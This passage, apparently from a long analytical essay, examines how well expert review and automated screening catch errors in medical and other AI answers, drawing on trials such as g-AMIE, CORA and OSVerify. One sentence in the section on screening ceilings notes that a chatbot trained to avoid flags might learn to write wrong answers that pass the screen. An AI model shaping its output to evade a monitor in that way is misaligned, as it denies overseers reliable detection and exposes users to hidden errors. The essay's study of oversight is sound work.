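In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review at Google. They used g-AMIE, a version of the company's experimental medical chatbot, AMIE. It asks patients about their symptoms and history but may not tell them what is wrong or what to do. It then writes a note for a doctor, with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The patient receives the message only after the doctor approves it.

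Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians followed the same rules as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty primary care doctors with a median of 12 years' experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They could edit almost everything, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 primary care doctors rated the work before and after editing.

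g-AMIE's work came out ahead. An automated grader found the correct diagnosis at the top of the list in 81.7 percent of g-AMIE's scenarios, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the early-career doctors. The reviewing doctors sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of scenarios. A review took about 60 percent as long as a full consultation by text, so a doctor who could otherwise see 30 patients could oversee 50. (The consultation times come from an earlier study of AMIE, because nobody in this trial held ordinary consultations.)

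But the reviewing doctors' edits did little for the diagnoses. In 56 of g-AMIE's 60 scenarios (93.3 percent), the edits failed to improve diagnostic quality, and in 13 (21.7 percent) they reduced it. The 93.3 percent overstates the problem, since nobody can improve a diagnosis that is already right. It is more troubling that the edits made the diagnosis worse in 13 scenarios and better in only four. If edits were equally likely to help or to harm, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20.

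The reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis more often when a person had written the draft. They improved it in 20 percent of the early-career doctors' scenarios and 16.7 percent of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', compared with 6.7 percent of g-AMIE's. The formula predicts this, because weaker drafts contain more mistakes to fix.

Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons for caution:

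- The pattern could be regression toward the mean, in which drafts with very high scores tend to score lower the second time whatever anyone does to them.
- The reviewers had no training in this kind of oversight, and several said in interviews that they wanted more freedom to contact patients or send them for urgent care.
- Many edits removed invented details or added warnings, which the ratings captured poorly.
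- The reviewers and the raters may have had different purposes in mind, such as billing or clear communication with the patient.
- The patients were actors, the conversations were text only, and the scenarios did not represent ordinary practice. The unfamiliar way of working probably made the clinicians look worse than they are.

Edits also improved some parts of the plan, such as advice on follow-up, but made the choice of tests worse. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, though a company selling medical AI under a doctor's supervision would presumably prefer to find that supervision helps. The caveats make it hard to conclude that experienced doctors damage good drafts, but the trial showed no sign that they improved g-AMIE's diagnoses overall.

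### How often experts disagree

The trial also shows that reviewers are hard to grade. The reviewing doctors believed about 40 percent of the sections they read needed clinically important changes. The raters, who had just as much experience, judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases. Some of the edits the raters counted as harmful may have been sound.

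People disagree even on simpler judgments. During the development of g-AMIE, medical students labeled which of 1,309 turns from earlier conversations contained individual medical advice. All three raters of a turn agreed 80 percent of the time. If every turn has a correct label and each rater independently finds it with probability *q*, all three agree with probability *q*³ + (1 − *q*)³. This is 80 percent when *q* is about 0.93, so each rater would be wrong about 7 percent of the time.

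Disagreement of this size limits what a single check can show. One such rater would judge a flawless AI to be 93 percent accurate. If an AI got 300 of every 10,000 answers wrong, the rater would flag 278 of them, but also about 700 correct answers. Fewer than three in ten flags would be right, and if the rater's judgments were final, the error rate would rise from 3 to 7.2 percent.

A second rater who checks only the flagged answers could fix most of this with about 10 percent more work. If both raters must object to stop an answer, they stop 258 wrong answers and 50 right ones, and the error rate falls to 0.9 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because experts who trained on the same textbooks share some mistakes. Judging a whole answer about medicines is also harder than labeling one line of chat, and sometimes there is no single right answer.

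### Why reviewers miss errors

The best numbers on missed errors come from a study of dermatologists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

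The physicians benefited, going from 70.8 percent right to 82.6 percent. But CORA alone was right 87.5 percent of the time, calculated from the published counts. The table divides the 736 decisions by who was right at the start.

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 | 61 |
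| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

These physicians answered questions with an AI's help, which is a little different from approving its drafts. If their final answers count as reviews of CORA's, they corrected 31 of its 92 errors, a catch rate of 34 percent, and changed 67 of its 644 right answers to wrong ones, a false-correction rate of 10 percent. The error rate rose from 12.5 to 17.4 percent. With reviewers like these, checking would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24 percent of the time.

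In 17 of the 61 errors that got through, the physician had the right answer and gave it up. This is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong output because the AI produced or endorsed it. In the other 44, the physician was wrong from the start and never reached the right answer, so most of the missed errors came from not knowing the answer. If physicians had kept every right answer they started with, the catch rate would have reached only 52 percent.

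The overreliance was strongly linked to citations. Physicians who started out right and saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in its citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the cause may partly run the other way, since a physician who is already wavering may read a citation more generously. Paying attention to the citations was still reasonable, because they misled physicians in a few cases but helped them correct their own mistakes in many more. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent when they did not.

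Other experiments differ on how common overreliance is. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI came with a visual explanation. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's opinion in 0.6 percent of observations and adopted a wrong AI answer in 0.2 percent. The matching figures for the skin doctors are 3.1 and 2.3 percent. These are percentages of all observations, including those where the AI was right, so a more accurate AI would lower them even if readers trusted it just as blindly. Pathologists can also compare the AI's answer with the tissue, whereas a pharmacist reading a stranger's chat has little to compare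 it with.

CORA was wrong on one question in eight, often enough to keep a physician alert. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which introduces a safety test for medical AI, warns, as Feigh does, that high accuracy can raise the risk that the remaining errors slip through. In the formula, *c* then falls along with *e*. If the pharmacist's catch rate dropped from 60 to 30 percent as errors became rarer, her break-even point would rise from 4.8 to 9.1 percent. The AI's error rate would be falling while the error rate above which her check helps was rising. How steeply catch rates fall is much less certain than the direction.

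The evidence on time pressure is indirect. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (also described in *AI Consilium*), physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer over them. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues had nine primary care doctors write plans for 200 written cases and then revise them after seeing an AI's plan (*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, 2026). The share of plans that followed published guidance rose from 50.5 to 70 percent. No comparison group revised its plans without the AI, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look. If some of the benefit comes from extra time, a reviewer with a queue of other cases is likely to lose that part.

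### When the AI is better than the expert

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36 percent of cases with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

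The physicians worked alone, and many of the journal's cases would normally go to specialists or a team. The cases were also simulations, so the scores don't show what would have happened to patients. But epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a separate *Science* study in which OpenAI's older o1 model also did better than physicians, including on real emergency cases. The models' lead varies by task. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers research in which models were good at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider before reaching it.

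Microsoft didn't test what happens when one of these physicians reviews the system's work, but a rough estimate is possible if the physician and the AI make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 of the very hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong, and the physician knows the right diagnosis in about six of those. The AI gets the other 83 right, and the physician favors a wrong diagnosis in about 53 of those. She therefore has nearly nine chances to spoil an answer for each chance to fix one. To do more good than harm, she must be nearly nine times as likely to overrule the AI when she is right as when she is wrong. For the emergency cases, the ratio is four and a half.

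The skin doctors had an easier job but still fell well short. Only CORA was right in 171 cases, and only the doctors were right in 48. To match CORA, they therefore needed to be 3.6 times as likely to resist it when they were right as when they were wrong. They were only 1.8 times as likely, ending up right in 65 percent of the cases where they should have held firm and staying wrong in 36 percent of those where they should have given way. They also tended to find the same questions hard as CORA did, which made the ratio they had to meet higher than it would have been if their errors were independent. The reviewing physician may do better than her own score of 36 percent suggests, because it is often easier to recognize a correct diagnosis than to think of it. Her score measures what she can come up with herself, and she might well accept an answer that she would never have reached.

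*AI Consilium* lists three randomized trials that compared doctors using AI with the AI alone, two by Goh and colleagues and one from 2026 by Everett and colleagues. The doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in any of them. In the 2026 trial, this was true whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, although both arrangements did better than doctors with conventional resources. The nine doctors in the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues scored 70 percent with AI help, while the weakest of seven Google models scored 71.6 percent alone and without web search on a larger set of similar cases. The scoring favored the models because it penalized omissions more than unnecessary tests, and doctors write short plans.

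There is a serious case for leaving the expert out when the AI is clearly better than she is. Her review delays the answer, and if she can overrule the AI, she will probably make some good answers worse. The case for keeping her rests on several benefits, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

She makes different mistakes from the AI, and this benefit is real. The skin doctors knew the right answer to 48 of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong. If somebody could always have told which of the two to believe, the error rate would have been 6 percent, half of CORA's own. Instead it was 17.4 percent, because the doctors could not tell well enough when to trust themselves. Experts have knowledge that could improve a good AI's answers, but letting them overrule it at will is a poor way to use that knowledge. (Some ways of presenting an AI's advice may reduce overreliance,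 which would recover part of the loss.)

The evidence for experts is stronger on local and practical matters. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that AI models scored 11 points lower on international versions of a case than on American ones. They also cite a clinic study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's, and another in which AI models recommended more expensive care than the doctors treating the patients. One of the nine doctors in their own study rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it. Some of this advantage will shrink as AI systems get better information. Giving the models the right regional guideline cut the 11-point gap to about five. But a pharmacist who knows that the nearest clinic can't do a blood test until Thursday can add information that no guideline contains.

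Accountability is harder to weigh against accuracy, because an expert can provide it without improving the answer. If a licensed professional approves an answer and a patient comes to harm, the patient has somebody to complain to and a regulator has somebody to discipline. A society can reasonably want this even from a reviewer who catches very few errors. It should then count the reviewer's hours as time spent on having someone responsible, and not assume that they also improve the answers.

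Protection against rare failures is probably the most popular reason to keep a person involved, and it has the weakest evidence. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts reliably corrected the details it had invented, but trials of this size provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. A failure that affects one patient in 20 has about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 60 scenarios, and one that affects one in 1,000 will usually be absent. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, the AI models made their worst kind of error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency, in fewer than 1 percent of 3,200 cases. Doctors working alone did so in four cases out of 200, and in two after seeing the AI's plan. Those counts are too small to show who is safer, or that an expert would catch the AI's rare failures. If reviewers do become less watchful as errors become rarer, they are most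 likely to miss these errors.

Some of these conclusions may not hold in real clinics. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a large trial in which an AI assistant improved clinicians' treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures at 14 days, so better plans may not mean healthier patients. Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital talk to MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. That should show whether it still outperforms physicians outside a simulation. To find out whether a physician's review helps, the researchers would also have to let some of the physicians correct the system's assessments, then count how many errors they fix and how many they introduce.

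## Which answers should get the expert's time?

When only 2 percent of a chatbot's answers are wrong, the pharmacist in the earlier example adds more errors than she removes if she reviews them all. She can do much better by reviewing only the answers most likely to be wrong. Screening is an inexpensive but fallible first pass that decides which answers an expert sees. Software scores every answer for how likely it is to be wrong, perhaps by having a second AI model compare it with a drug reference. Experts then work down the list from the highest score until their time runs out, and the remaining answers go to users unchecked.

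Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about medicines, 200 of them wrong, and pharmacists have time to check about 500. If they choose answers at random, about 10 of those they check will be wrong. If they instead use a screen that flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 3.5 percent of right ones, they will get 160 wrong answers and 343 right ones, or 503 to check. Random selection would take about 8,000 checks to include that many wrong answers. The 40 wrong answers the screen misses will reach users without being checked by an expert.

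The table adds the rates from the earlier example, in which the pharmacist spends ten minutes on each check, fixes 60 percent of the wrong answers she sees, and spoils 3 percent of the right ones.

| What the pharmacists check | Checks | Hours | Errors met | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| A random selection | 500 | 83 | 10 | 6 | 15 | 209 |
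| What the screen flags | 503 | 84 | 160 | 96 | 10 | 114 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 1,667 | 200 | 120 | 294 | 374 |

Her skill is the same in every row. The screen helps because nearly a third of the answers it sends her are wrong, and her review does more good than harm whenever that share is above 4.8 percent. The screen may also keep her alert, since she now sees 11 or 12 errors in a day of 36 checks, instead of fewer than one. But a flag could make her too suspicious. If she changed 10 percent of the right answers she saw to wrong ones, as the skin doctors did with CORA's, 138 answers would be wrong afterwards.

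Setting the screen to flag more answers can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a looser setting catches 90 percent of wrong answers but flags 10 percent of right ones. The pharmacists then have to check 1,160 answers, 657 more than under the stricter setting, and the extra answers include only 20 wrong ones. Because just 3 percent of the extra answers are wrong, the pharmacists would correct 12 wrong answers and change 19 right answers to wrong ones. They should stop working down the list when the share of wrong answers among the next few falls to the break-even point, even if they have hours left.

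For the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day, a screen like the first one would cut the number of experts needed for ten-minute checks from 1.1 million to about 56,000. At the same error rate, it would also let through 160,000 wrong answers a day.

### Harm prevented per minute

A list sorted by chance of error can still waste an expert's time. Some likely errors would hurt nobody, and others concern questions that the expert can't settle either. It makes more sense to rank answers by how much harm a minute of checking should prevent:

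harm prevented per minute = chance of error × harm if wrong × catch rate ÷ minutes per check

Here are four made-up questions, with harm on an arbitrary scale of points.

| Question | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Catch rate | Minutes | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two little-studied supplements is better for sleep? | 40% | 2 | 20% | 30 | 0.3 |
| Which form of vitamin D does the body absorb best? | 30% | 1 | 80% | 5 | 2.9 |
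| Can I add this painkiller to my blood pressure tablet? | 10% | 10 | 60% | 10 | 3.6 |
| How much of this fever medicine can I give my toddler? | 5% | 20 | 95% | 2 | 28.5 |

The two rankings are in exactly opposite order. An expert who prioritizes answers by their chance of error starts with those about supplements, where an hour of her time does about one-ninetieth as much good as an hour spent checking answers about toddlers' doses.

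The rule ignores the harm the expert does when she makes a right answer wrong, which matters most when an answer is probably right. Checking the painkiller answer prevents 0.6 points of harm on average. If she spoils 3 percent of right answers, and a spoiled answer is as harmful as a missed error, each check also causes an average of 0.27 points of harm, which cuts the benefit nearly in half.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar rule that uses how fixable an error is in place of the catch rate. They built 720 answers from public questions about company finances and scientific claims, and planted errors of five kinds in half of them. Reviewers could look at 144. Ranking by chance of error and ranking by the full rule both filled the list almost entirely with wrong answers. But the risk ranking included only about 43 errors that a reviewer could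 correct directly from the source, while the full rule included about 102. (Every check cost the same, so the experiment didn't test dividing by time.)

The rule led to more corrections, but the share of errors that nobody reviewed, weighted by severity, rose from 55 to 67 percent. The rule selected none of the 60 overstretched claims for review. These are statements that go beyond what their source supports. Park and colleagues had set the fixability weights by hand, and they rated such claims as very hard to fix because the source doesn't supply a single right replacement. They also gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer, which a pharmacist can do even when she can't correct it. The answer about the painkiller has much the same fault as the overstretched claims, yet she could repair it after asking one question about kidneys.

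The result depends on those weights. The advantage disappeared when the researchers raised the numbers behind the fixability scores by 0.2. A company using the rule would have to estimate fixability from reviews by real experts, or it could steer experts away from the errors that only they can find. Harm is even harder to estimate, but rough categories may be enough when some answers are 20 times as dangerous as others.

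### A ceiling on what screening can do

A company can screen more answers, improve the screen or hire more experts. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, worked out how these combine when many records are cheap to scan and few people are free to examine them. The formula is roughly

gain = *I*ᵥₑᵣ · *B* · (*p* + *c*√(*JK*/*B*))

where:

- *K* is the number of records that the system screens;
- *B* is the number that experts then verify;
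- *p*, the prevalence, is the share of records that would tell an expert something useful;
- *J* is the quality of the screen, measured as the bits of information its signal carries, per record, about whether the record is worth verifying;
- *I*ᵥₑᵣ is the information, in bits, that an expert gets from verifying one useful record;
- *c* is a constant no greater than √(ln 2/2), or about 0.59.

The gain is the total reduction in uncertainty, also in bits. The formula can be applied to chatbot answers by counting a wrong answer as a useful record. The part in parentheses is then the hit rate, the share of checked answers that are wrong. Random checking has a hit rate of *p*, and the screen can add at most *c*√(*JK*/*B*) to that rate.

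The square root arises because each further improvement in the hit rate takes more information than the last. The screen supplies *J* bits for each of *K* answers. If all those bits were used to choose the *B* answers that experts see, there would be *JK*/*B* bits per chosen answer. Raising the hit rate by an amount *d* takes at least 2*d*²/ln 2 bits per chosen answer, so doubling the improvement takes four times as much information. Setting this minimum equal to *JK*/*B* and solving for the largest possible *d* gives the square root.

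The screen in the first example carries about 0.059 bits per answer, compared with 0.141 for a perfect one. The formula caps its hit rate at 66 percent, or 330 errors, but there are only 200 to find, so the cap is no use for a screen this good. It is more informative for poor screens. A screen that flags 10 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones would send the pharmacists 510 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the cap would be 42. This screen carries a hundredth as much information as the good one, but the cap on what it can add to the hit rate is a tenth as large.

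In You's setting, screening more records helps find more good ones, as when a researcher skims a thousand abstracts to choose ten papers. A chatbot company presumably screens every answer already, so *K* grows only when people ask more questions, which also brings more errors. If the number of answers quadruples while the number of experts stays the same, the screen can help the experts see at most twice as many extra errors. Total errors quadruple, so the ceiling on the share the experts see falls by about half. The company can keep that ceiling up by quadrupling the number of experts or by building a screen that carries four times as much information per answer, though such a screen may not be possible.

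When experts can check only a tiny fraction of answers, the gain depends on how far the highest scores stand out from the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 5 percent average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.05 percent average 3.6. Being a hundred times as selective therefore less than doubles the average. With a heavy-tailed distribution (a Pareto distribution with exponent 4), the same two averages are 3.2 and 16. A screen that recognizes a few unmistakable errors, such as a dose ten times the maximum, is therefore valuable even if it is mediocre on everything else.

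The formula is an upper limit, and You proved that verifying the highest-scoring records achieves the same square-root growth when the screen is weak and the claims are independent. The model assumes that records are independent draws, that every check takes the same effort, and that verification always reveals whether a record was useful. Real experts miss errors, so they would gain less. The model also assumes that nobody shapes the records to get past the screen. A company could unintentionally break that assumption by training its chatbot to avoid flags, because the chatbot might learn to write wrong answers that pass the screen.

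### A screen built to protect rare good answers

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a better screen for mathematical proofs written by AI. Their method, OSVerify, relies on the idea that judging whether a particular step is wrong is easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes. One model, the proposer, searches the full solution for possible errors, then splits it into parts and searches each part. Another model, the validator, takes each suspected error together with the full solution and classifies the error as imaginary, minor or serious, repeating this 16 times. OSVerify rejects the solution if enough of the 16 classifications for any one error are "serious".

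This division of labor helped a good deal. When a model judged whole research-level solutions, it had a 68 percent chance of giving a random bad one a worse score than a random good one. When it judged individual suspected errors, the corresponding figure was 90 percent. (A different AI model decided which of those errors were really serious, so the comparison isn't exact.)

Experts read every solution that OSVerify passes. If *p* now stands for the share of solutions that are good, the number they read for each good solution that gets through is

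1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR)/(*p*(1 − FNR))

TNR is the share of bad solutions that the screen rejects, and FNR is the share of good ones that it rejects. Nie and colleagues put a limit on FNR and then raised TNR as far as they could. The table gives their results with FNR limited to 5 percent, for Putnam100 (university competition problems) and FirstProof-Eval (research problems). "Voting" means asking a model 16 times whether the whole solution is wrong. The last two columns apply the formula, assuming that one solution in 20 is good.

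| Screen | Bad solutions rejected, Putnam100 | Bad solutions rejected, FirstProof-Eval | Reviews per good solution, Putnam100 | Reviews per good solution, FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 35.9% | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 62.3% | 3.1 | 8.5 |

These tests are small, with 108 solutions in one set and 94 in the other. The researchers also chose the cut-off scores using the same solutions they tested on, which inflates every method's results. When they set OSVerify's cut-off on separate Putnam problems, it still rejected 45 of 58 bad solutions and only 2 of 50 good ones. They used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems too hard for the AI checking them. With stronger models, OSVerify found real mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints they gave it, though the main conclusions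 still held after correction.

OSVerify has the opposite job from a screen for lay users. In research, good solutions are rare and losing one is a serious setback, while a bad one that gets through only takes up some of an expert's time. Among chatbot answers, bad ones are rare, and any that get through go straight to the person who asked. If a screen with OSVerify's untrained Putnam100 rates were applied to the 10,000 answers about medicines, it would flag 141 wrong answers and 490 right ones. The other 59 wrong answers would reach users without an expert checking them. A screen for lay users should first limit missed errors, then flag as few right answers as it can within that limit.

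Separating the search for errors from the judgment of each one should still be useful. The proposer is instructed to look for missing cases, the errors that take an expert longest to notice. An expert can answer "Does this reply need a warning about kidneys?" much more easily than "Is anything wrong with this reply?" But on a third set of problems, the method used about 187,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per solution, far more than most people's medical questions would justify. A short answer should need far fewer.

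### Who should trigger a check?

Leaving it to users to request checks could miss most errors, even though users know what is at stake and may have facts that the chatbot lacks. The woman with the bad back has no reason to ask, because nothing in the reply seems wrong to her. Even if users were twice as likely to request a check when their answer was wrong, they might do so for 10 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Those are the rates of the poor screen described earlier, which sends the expert 20 of the 200 errors.

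Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for visible signs of error in answers from a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. They measured 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, in 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high confidence. More than two-thirds of the answers were wrong. A program trained on these features had only a 55 percent chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Large chatbots are far more accurate than this model, and the researchers didn't test people, who can also judge whether an answer makes sense. But users asking about a field they don't know may have little besides these features to judge by.

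An AI system can also trigger the check itself by deferring, which means handing a case to a person when its own confidence is low. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) worked out the best rule for a system whose experts have a queue. The system should defer when the expected harm from an error is greater than the burden of a review, including the delay for everyone who joins the queue later. If an error's harm is four times the burden of a review and there is no queue, the system should defer any answer that is less than 75 percent likely to be right. If the harm is 100 times the burden, the threshold rises to 99 percent. The threshold falls as the queue grows, so an answer that an expert would review at a quiet time may go unchecked at a busy one.

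To apply such a rule, the system has to learn how often it is right at each level of confidence. In this setup it learns that only from the experts, who grade only the answers it defers. If it overestimates its accuracy at one level, it stops deferring those answers and gets no grades showing that many are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use a worst-case estimate of its accuracy at each level until enough reviews support a higher one. Random audits, which a later section covers, can also find errors in answers the system would never have deferred.

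Handing over the whole decision can also waste what the expert knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that deferral can be worse than combining the expert's information with the AI's, for instance with the expert taking a patient's history and giving it to the AI. A pharmacist could ask the woman about her kidneys, type in the answer and let the chatbot revise its advice. That might take the pharmacist two minutes instead of ten.

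### Errors made with confidence

Deferral only works if wrong answers tend to come with low confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence had about ten times as large an effect on whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined to answer as other predictors, such as the difficulty of the question. This is how deferral should work, but it also means a confident error goes straight to the user.

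Such errors are common even in recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The models rated 72 percent of their wrong answers at 80 or more, and only 9 percent below 50. If the 200 wrong answers about medicines followed the same pattern, a rule that sent the expert only answers rated below 80 would miss 144 of them.

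Other evidence is more encouraging. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields including health and law. It measures how often a model that fails to get a question right gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The lowest rate is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+. This test penalizes wrong answers but not refusals, while the six-lab study didn't score refusals at all, which may explain part of the difference. Models that decline instead of guessing wrong could also overwhelm the experts. Suppose a model gets 60 of every 100 questions right and has a rate of 4 percent on the rest. It gives fewer than two wrong answers, but leaves about 38 questions unanswered or only partly answered. The test is deliberately hard, so the number would be lower for everyday questions,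 but experts who can check one answer in 20 have little time for the questions a model leaves open.

Some confident errors come from training. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found in *Know When You're Wrong* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, tends to make it overconfident. Other confident errors occur because the model lacks a fact and has no sign that it needs it. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), a model answered questions that depended on definitions it hadn't seen, and its stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 65 percent of the time. Once it had the definitions, its confidence became a good guide to its errors. The chatbot that doesn't know about the woman's kidneys is in a similar position, since its confidence may be justified for most adults.

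Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree is a common alternative to asking how sure it is. This helped considerably with the Apple model, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Saketos and colleagues asked a small Qwen model medical exam questions 20 times each, and when all 20 answers to a question agreed, they were right only 79 percent of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models get larger, while consistent ones stay about as frequent or increase.

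A screen can therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the chatbot improves. Suppose 120 of the 200 errors are inconsistent and 80 are consistent, and the screen catches 80 percent of the inconsistent errors and 10 percent of the consistent ones. It catches 104, or 52 percent. If a better model makes only 30 inconsistent errors but the same 80 consistent ones, the screen catches 32 out of 110, or 29 percent. Users are better off, since 78 undetected errors reach them instead of 96. But anyone who assumes the screen still catches half of all errors will believe the chatbot is safer than it is.

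A second model can catch some of the first model's confident errors, because different models often make different mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a model answered consistently, disagreement with other models helped separate its wrong answers from its right ones. As with the second opinions in Goldman's formula, this check fails when both models make the same mistake, such as leaving out the warning about kidneys.

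A fixed rule can select answers by topic, regardless of anyone's confidence. A company could, for example, send every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. The report-writing tool for patients with chronic diseases used a similar rule to mark cases as urgent. Such rules are easy to explain and audit, but they can send experts many answers that are already correct. If questions about combinations make up 500 of the 10,000 answers and 4 percent of those answers are wrong, the pharmacists would check 500 answers to reach 20 errors. At their usual rates, they would fix 12 of those errors and make 14 correct answers wrong, so the rule is worthwhile only if the errors they fix are more dangerous than the ones they introduce.

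Combining the rule with a screen would be better, using the topic to estimate the harm and the screen to estimate the chance of error. The chatbot can apply some rules without an expert. For example, it could ask everyone who wants to add a painkiller to a blood pressure tablet whether they have kidney problems, and send only those who say yes or don't know to a pharmacist. That would catch the woman's case if she knows about her kidneys or says she isn't sure. But somebody has to write the question in advance, so it protects people only from dangers experts already know about.

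## How much can AI assistance stretch an expert's hour?

A screen decides which answers reach the pharmacist, but she still needs about ten minutes for each one. AI tools can help her during those ten minutes in four ways:

- finding evidence, such as the paragraph about kidneys in a drug reference, and quoting it beside the answer;
- splitting the answer into claims that she can examine one at a time;
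- pointing to likely errors, including omissions, as OSVerify's proposer does for proofs;
- drafting a verdict with reasons, which she then approves or changes, much as doctors did with g-AMIE's notes.

Suppose she spends four of the ten minutes looking things up and six thinking about the patient. A perfect search tool would raise her throughput from six checks an hour to ten. For the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day, it would cut the number of experts needed from 1.1 million to about 670,000. To go further, a tool would have to do some of the thinking, and then it can also change how many errors she catches. Both effects show up in one formula:

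errors fixed per hour = checks per hour × share of answers that are wrong × catch rate

In the queue from the earlier screen, 32 percent of answers are wrong and the expert catches 60 percent of those, so she fixes 1.1 errors an hour. A tool that doubled her speed but lowered her catch rate to 40 percent would raise that to 1.5 an hour. But if she already had time to check all 503 answers, she would fix 64 errors with the tool instead of 96 without it. Studies that measure only time or only accuracy can miss this trade-off.

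### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on these forms of help. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The researchers then built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

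They also recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. The researchers had selected these participants for general competence, but they were not experts in the subjects of the sentences or experienced fact-checkers. Working alone, the participants judged about 25 sentences an hour.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy | Sentences judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
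| One person | 75.1% | 478 |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% | 372 |
| The AI | 87.7% | 236 |
| The AI, with people taking its 280 least certain cases | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 167 |

People were right less often than the AI overall, but more often where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority answer from unaided people was right 71.3 percent of the time. When people could see the AI's search results and quotes, their majority answer was right 84.5 percent of the time.

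Even perfect human judgment on the 280 sentences passed to people would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5 percent, because the AI was also wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it judged alone. If five people judge each of the 280 sentences, at about 15 an hour per person with the evidence in front of them, the work takes about 95 person-hours, or nearly an hour and a half for each of the 69 errors removed.

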